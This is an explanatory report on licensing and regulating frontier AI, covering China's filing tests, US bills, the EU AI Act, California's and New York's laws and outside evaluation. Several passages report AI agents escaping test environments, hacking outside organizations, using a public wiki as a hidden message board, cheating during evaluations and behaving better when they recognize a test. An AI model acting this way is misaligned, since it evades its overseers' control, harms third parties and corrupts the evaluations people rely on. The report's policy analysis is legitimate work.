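Type approval saves a maker from repeating the same tests in 27 countries, but the approved car may still need local permission to operate as a taxi. California's approach lets officials watch a company on a few streets before allowing it onto more. Neither approval proves that a car will drive well everywhere, since a permit based on driving in San Francisco, for example, provides little evidence of how the car would handle snow in Boston.

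### What makes these approvals workable

Both regulators approve a product for a defined use. UpDoc's intended use specified the patients, the disease and the decision, and California requires a company to name the conditions in which its car can drive. General-purpose models lack such limits, which is one of the main difficulties in licensing them.

It also helps that the harm is fairly easy to recognize. Officials can compare an insulin dose with the doctor's plan and count crashes per million miles. But regulators may require less evidence than they could, since so few authorized medical devices have been tested in trials of patient outcomes. Harm is harder to measure for a danger such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because a regulator can't wait for a few cases to happen before setting a limit.

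Both systems also depend on a regulator that can withdraw permission and a company that can then stop the product. Cruise could park its cars, and UpDoc could stop its cloud service from issuing doses. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers could also switch it off. But if the developer has released the model for download, a regulator could forbid further distribution but could not recall the copies people already have.

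## Licensing general-purpose AI: China's registration and proposals elsewhere

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license for a general-purpose model. China comes closest, because a company must pass a government review before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had passed by October 31, 2026.

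### Who must register in China

The duty to register comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that only studies a model or uses it internally doesn't have to register. A public service must register if it can shape public opinion or mobilize people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). This criterion is broad enough to cover most chatbots.

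The full procedure has three steps:

1. The provider carries out a security assessment of its training data, its model and its safety measures, and writes a report.
2. The provincial cyberspace office reviews the report and supporting documents, and may test the service itself.
3. The national regulator makes the final review and adds the service to its public list with a number.

The regulator calls this "filing", but in practice it works much like a license because the provider needs a favorable review before launch.

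Apps that directly call an already filed model have a lighter route. For example, a travel website that adds a trip planner built on such a model registers only with its local cyberspace office. By the end of October, 955 apps and features had done this. Both filed and registered services must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, which users can look up.

Providers of influential recommendation algorithms and of synthetic media must also file their algorithms under separate rules, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun.

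The Interim Measures set no fine of their own for failing to register. Authorities apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws provide none, officials can warn the company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. In July 2026 the regulator reported that the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That figure covers many kinds of violations, so it doesn't show how many of the products were unregistered.

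The list is growing quickly. It had 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator added 48 services in January and February 2026, and 133 in September and October. Three of those 133 run on phones, and one is for humanlike companionship or conversation, a category that has had its own rules since July.

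### The test and its pass marks

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets detailed criteria for the provider's security assessment. It took effect on November 1, 2025, according to an English translation (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but providers have good reason to follow it because its introduction describes it as supporting filing and registration.

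The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. AGORA's archived translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, has the same division into training data, the model and safety measures. The older document already used a bank of 2,000 questions and a 90% pass mark.

The current standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations and seven other people's rights. The last two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

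| What the assessor checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | — | 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of every listed risk, in both checks |
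| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords. It updates the keywords weekly and the question banks monthly. Before collecting data from a source, it checks a sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

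The bank of questions that the model should answer is meant to catch models that refuse too much. It must include at least 20 questions each on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking every political question.

Suppose Tanzhou, an invented company, tests its new chatbot. Human reviewers find problems in 62 of 1,000 answers, and software flags 85 of another 1,000. The pass rates are 93.8% and 91.5%, both above the required 90%. The chatbot also passes the next part, refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But Tanzhou fails overall because the chatbot refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6%, and the limit is 5%.

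Tanzhou retrains the model to be more forthcoming and runs all the tests again, since the change could make it answer questions it should refuse. The model now refuses 286 of the first 300 questions (95.3%) and 12 of the second 300 (4%), and the other rates stay about the same. Tanzhou passes, although its model still gives a problematic answer to about one test question in 16.

The 90% mark applies to all the risks together. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in Tanzhou's bank are about trade secrets, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. The model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. An official who wants to know how a service handles a particular risk therefore needs the results for that risk.

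Still, this is a stricter kind of test than most in the West. China's standard sets the same limits for every company, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act let each company choose its own. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so Tanzhou can't reach 90% by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fall short.

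The figures are less comparable than they look, however, because each provider can write its own questions. Tanzhou's 93.8% may reflect easier questions than a competitor's 91%. The provincial office can reduce this problem by asking its own questions.

The standard is also weak on updates, because it requires only that the provider have a procedure for reassessing a model in-house after an important change. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

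### Political content, ordinary harms and weapons

Much of the test concerns political control. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. A Western buyer would not normally count a failure on these as a safety problem, and might prefer a model that fails.

But the same group also covers terrorism, violence and pornography, and most of the other groups contain risks that would be familiar to a Western company, such as age discrimination, defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to someone's physical or mental health. The standard requires at least 400 of the 2,000 questions to cover the "socialist core values" group, 450 to cover discrimination and 280 to cover the remaining 14 risks. The provider decides how to divide the other 870.

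None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. A tester could include a question about making a pathogen in the terrorism or national security category, but a question bank with no such questions would still meet the minimum number of questions. The 90% pass mark is also unsuited to these dangers. It may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a model that gave usable weapons instructions one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

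To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators have to measure how much it adds to what that person could do alone, usually over many steps. China's test mostly classifies single answers. A filing number therefore shows that a service passed a review of its content and data, but provides very little information about severe risks. The rules also cover only public services, so they don't apply to a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally.

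### Proposals in the United States since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how openly OpenAI called for licensing that year and how far the politics then moved in the other direction. Altman's position also changed, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

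Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a legislative framework for AI in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage risks, test before deployment and report incidents.

Academics were working on similar plans. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues discussed licenses for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them, alongside safety standards and registration. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a smaller first step, in which developers would register large models with the government so that officials would know what exists before writing stricter rules.

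Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 (S. 2938), dropped the license requirement. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy within 90 days. The text before the U.S. Congress would forbid deploying such a system without complying and set a fine of at least $1 million a day.

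To comply, developers would have to take part in the program and give the department the information it asks for. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would gain no direct power to regulate, but considers the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties. This seems right, since an agency that can demand a model's details under threat of a daily fine has a lot of influence over its developer.

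Interest revived in September 2026, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block a model's release, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The bill's text had not been published at that point, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a Reuters report.

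Three more detailed proposals were under discussion in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | What it would require before release | Who would test | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval for advanced models | Independent verification organizations | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Meeting safety standards set by the government, which could block a release | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Discussion draft |
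| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models | Independent verification organizations | Revised version of a bill from July |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full license. The difference between a license and a power to block matters most when officials are slow or undecided, because a developer that needs a license has to wait for them, while one subject only to a power to block can release its model unless they act in time.

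Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Officially, though, the federal reviews of new frontier models are voluntary. An executive order set them up shortly before June 4, according to CQ-Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the MONITOR Act in some respects. Evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The draft follows an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

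None of these proposals had become law by early December. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation", and President Trump called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax.

### The argument for licensing

The argument depends on five premises:

1. The most capable models could seriously harm people who have no say in how companies build them.
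2. Some of that harm would be irreversible, so fines and lawsuits afterward would come too late.
3. Companies that compete with one another will take too many risks if they set their own limits.
4. Assessors can tell before release whether a model is too dangerous.
5. The government can stop a developer that has no license.

A critic needs to reject only one of them. Few people in the debate deny that companies face pressure to hurry, and the risk of serious harm has become harder to dismiss. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups pointed to AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent evaluations, but not specifically for licenses.

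The premise about irreversible harm depends on how a developer releases its model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the government could allow the release and order a shutdown when problems appear, as California did with Cruise's driverless taxis. A shutdown would not undo past attacks, but it would prevent others. If anyone can download the model, the release cannot be reversed, so the case for a check beforehand is much stronger.

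### Would a license protect the big companies?

A company with a large legal staff can handle a license application more easily than a startup can. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licenses would concentrate the market in a few firms. Lawmakers have worried about this too. S. 5616, a bill on extreme AI risks in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress, stated that new requirements should not "bar new entrants".

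Supporters reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone, and the companies still covered could afford to apply. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set its threshold at 10^26 training operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It required registration and yearly audits only for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

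China's experience partly supports this reply, since its system has let through 1,245 services and so has not limited the market to a handful of firms. But China's test costs much less than a serious study of weapons risks, so an American license could be much harder to get. Another danger is that companies that help write a test can make it suit their own models. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted China's standard.

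### What about models that anyone can download?

An American license wouldn't bind a developer in another country. If licensing delayed American models, some customers might switch to foreign ones they can download. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected falling costs to let many more developers build powerful models, which would make licensing harder to enforce.

One reply is to regulate the companies that offer a model to the public as well as its developer. China does this with its lighter route, which gives app makers a strong reason to choose a model that has already passed. A similar rule elsewhere could keep unlicensed models out of app stores and cloud services. It would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded model on a private computer, so the objection remains strong for the worst misuse. Licensing could still delay the release of such a model, which would give others time to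 prepare defenses.

### Are the tests good enough?

Evaluators can show that a model helped with a dangerous task, but they can't show that no user will ever get it to help. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. A license based on poor tests could do more harm than no license, because customers and officials would trust the model more than they should.

The best reply is that a regulator could license AI in stages, as California does with driverless cars, so a license wouldn't have to depend on a test score. The regulator could first approve release to a limited group, require strong protection against theft of the model, and withdraw permission if monitoring revealed a problem. This makes the premise about assessors much easier to accept for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for a downloadable one, which can't be returned to an earlier stage after release.

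### Does the government know enough?

AI companies pay far more than government agencies and know their own models best. A regulator without enough experts might approve whatever it receives, or delay everything because it can't tell which models are dangerous. S. 2938 would make either outcome more likely because it provides no new funding for the evaluation program, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

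The newer bills propose different remedies. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn how the models work but might also come to share the companies' views. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use private assessors, and the government would need enough expertise to supervise them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which would give an agency time to hire and train people. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The draft lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the Secretary would have to decide on the first ones before most of the new evaluators had started work.

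## What the law demands of the developers of frontier models

Frontier developers in the United States and Europe have legal duties but don't need a license. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three require developers to assess severe risks, write down how they manage them and report serious incidents. A developer that does all this doesn't receive a certificate, because none of these laws has an authority declare a model safe.

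### Which models the laws cover

The laws use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough sign of its capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

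California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and reserve most duties for "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

Suppose Wexholm, an invented company with $2 billion in revenue, trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to this model, but the state laws don't. If Wexholm trains its next model with ten times as much compute, all three laws will apply.

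### What the EU requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The provider must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

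Article 55, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks

Article 55 doesn't set a score that a model must reach or require anyone outside the company to test it.

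### The code of practice and outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills in many of the details. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but until a harmonized standard is available, a company can follow it to show that it meets Article 55. Companies that don't follow the code must show the Commission that they comply by other means. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

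Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still comply with the Act.

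Signatories write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each level. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. Their risk assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it sets the criteria itself.

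Unlike Article 55, the code calls for independent external evaluators. They must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions:

1. The model is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. The company must show this with benchmark scores and must know of no changes that could increase the risk.
2. The company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

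After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model so they can look for problems, unless the first exception applies.

Both exceptions are understandable, because repeating every test after a minor update would waste scarce expertise, and few people are qualified to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. But the company decides whether an exception applies and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. A 20-day search for such specialists could easily fail, especially if the company offers little money or access. The company sends most of its reasoning to the AI Office rather than publishing it, so a buyer may have to ask whether outsiders tested a particular model.

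### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment signed in March 2026 dropped that prohibition and replaced the text with one much closer to California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* compares the two states' laws.

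Both states require large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

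The company must also publish a report on each new model by the day it releases the model. The report summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither state requires outside evaluators, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but in New York they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

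A large developer must also assess the catastrophic risk from using its models internally and send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months. They go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. The summaries are confidential, but they let officials learn about models that the public can't yet use.

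In both states, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes misleading claims about its safety practices. New York allows up to $3 million for later violations. A $1 million penalty would be 0.05% of Wexholm's annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $60 million. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little, because a vague promise is hard to break. The laws require a detailed framework, but how much detail companies provide in practice will depend on the officials who read it.

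New York also has a requirement similar to licensing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the costs of the state office that handles the filings. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed.

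New York's list is a register, and the law doesn't require the office to examine any model before listing its developer. A place on the list therefore gives buyers no evidence that a developer's models are safe. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes.

### Which incidents a developer must report

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The new state laws may not require developers to report such incidents.

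Suppose one of Wexholm's agents breaks out of a test, hacks another company and copies its customers' data. It causes $2 million in damage but hurts nobody. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and California gives them 15 days. The term has the same meaning in both states and covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), and this leads to death or injury
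- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in Wexholm's case, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three probably don't apply. The fourth might apply if the agent deceived Wexholm, unless the company had designed the test to provoke deception. Wexholm could therefore have no clear duty in either state to report a serious break-in.

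The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice sets deadlines for first reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Wexholm would probably have to report the break-in to the AI Office, unless the Act's exemption for research covers it.

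### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules for developers since August 2, 2026. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If these don't settle its concerns, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. A company can be fined for breaking the rules, giving a false or incomplete answer, or refusing access to a model.

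The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Sources differ on who received these first requests. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reports that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Cornelißen cites a report that most went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests by mid-October. Constantin adds that the two companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the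 requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The timing of OpenAI's incident report may also become an issue. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but a spokesman would not say when. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the matter for weeks, although the Act requires reports without undue delay.

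The AI Office could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). These would be the first cases under the rules for general-purpose models.

The companies have a plausible defense. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. It doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned tests outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape very well.

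On the other hand, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, a requirement that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also shouldn't cover tests of a model that is already on sale. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether the models involved were available in the EU at the time. If the defense succeeds for unreleased models, the AI Office would have little power over accidents inside a laboratory, however serious.

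### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

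1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

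The third layer goes further than the state laws, because neither California nor New York requires an outside auditor. Meta also signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's code, but the accord is much less specific. Press accounts of the one-page text mention no auditor qualifications, audit standard, deadline or duty to publish the findings. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a company could therefore pass even if its own limits are too loose.

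The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

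State law could give these promises some force. If Wexholm wrote the four layers into its published framework and then didn't hire an auditor, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for violating the framework. The frameworks are public, so a buyer can check whether a signatory has written the layers into its own.

### Who could stop a release?

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
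|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Companies that train and deploy frontier models |
| Documents | Technical file for officials; public summary of training data; framework and model report under the code | Public framework and model reports; summaries of internal risks for the state | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Reports to the board |
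| Incident reporting | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None reported |
| Outside assessment | Under the code, with two exceptions | Not required, but the developer must disclose any | Same as California | External auditor or evaluator |
| Enforcer | The Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | None |
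| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None |
| Start | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Signed September 29, 2026 |
| Official power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None in this law | None in this law, apart from the filing requirement | None |

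Only the EU's law gives officials a clear power to take a model off the market because of the risks it poses. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could use this power "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen.

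Unlike a licensing authority, the Commission would usually act only after people had started using the model. Before ordering a withdrawal, it may hold talks with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. Its power to order a withdrawal covers only the EU market.

California's and New York's frontier-model laws let the attorney general seek civil penalties after a violation, but they don't let officials block a model because it is too dangerous. The company decides whether to release the model, and it has to follow its own framework. Governments may have powers under other laws, though. Cornelißen cites American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable in the EU.

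A developer that calls its model "compliant with the EU AI Act" or "compliant with SB 53" is therefore usually giving its own opinion. A buyer can ask for the framework and the latest model report, then look for the company's limits, the test results and the names of any outside evaluators. If the report refers only to "third parties", the buyer should ask which risks they tested and whether they tested the version now on sale.

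## Having a frontier model assessed by outsiders

When a developer reports that "third parties" tested its model, it may mean that government scientists spent weeks trying to make the model write attack software, or that a few researchers read the company's own safety report and sent comments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as any customer, and that developers' reports sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

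### Abilities, safeguards and company practice

Wexholm, the hypothetical frontier developer, could ask an evaluator to examine what its model can do, how well its safeguards work, or whether the company follows its own safety framework.

| What the evaluator examines | A typical question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | With its safeguards off, can the model break into a well-defended computer network? | Whether it could do so with better tools or instructions |
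| The safeguards | Can testers get the model to help with an attack despite its training and filters? | Whether someone else will find a way that the testers didn't try |
| The company's practice | Did Wexholm run the tests its framework requires, and wait for the results before release? | Whether the framework's limits are strict enough |

One result can suggest that a model is dangerous while another suggests that it is safe. A model that can break into networks may still be reasonably safe to sell if filters and monitoring keep customers from using that ability, and one with poor filters may do little harm if it isn't capable of much. An audit of company practice resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because it checks whether Wexholm follows its own rules.

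### How an assessment proceeds

Wexholm and the evaluator first agree on a specific question, because "Is the model safe?" is too vague to test. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known private evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives separate methods for analyzing a developer's internal incidents, judging whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and measuring how much AI speeds up the developer's research.

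The developer and the evaluator then agree on what the evaluator may see. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. With more access, the evaluator might also get several versions of the model, the text in which the model reasons before it answers, and a way to switch off the filters. "White-box" access includes the model's parameters. To judge the company as well as the model, the evaluator also needs test logs, records of release decisions and interviews with staff.

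Developers worry about leaks, so evaluators need security rules of their own. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

The evaluator then tests the model, for example by giving it a computer and asking it to find and exploit a flaw in some software. It usually allows several attempts, because one failure doesn't show that the model can't succeed. The evaluator also needs to check the scores. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers, some of which METR had to take on trust, made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

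To test safeguards, the evaluator turns the filters back on and attacks the model again, or attacks the systems the company uses to monitor its own agents. METR has tested Anthropic's monitoring systems this way.

Finally, the evaluator writes a report, and the contract determines how much of it becomes public. The terms can differ a lot even between the same two organizations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. Sixteen days later METR published a much deeper assessment of Anthropic, this time with the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Without such a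 disclosure, a report could show no problems only because the company had them removed.

### Government and private evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

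NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. When a model refuses to answer, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where its staff and experts from other agencies can use information about weapons or hacking that a private evaluator couldn't see.

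CAISI's agreements provide for measurement and research, but CAISI doesn't issue a certificate. NIST's announcement doesn't name the models tested or give the results. "Tested by CAISI" therefore doesn't mean a model passed anything, and a buyer would have to ask the developer what CAISI found.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Brundage and colleagues report that the American and British institutes have piloted deeper access than most evaluators get, sometimes including a model's written reasoning and internal company documents.

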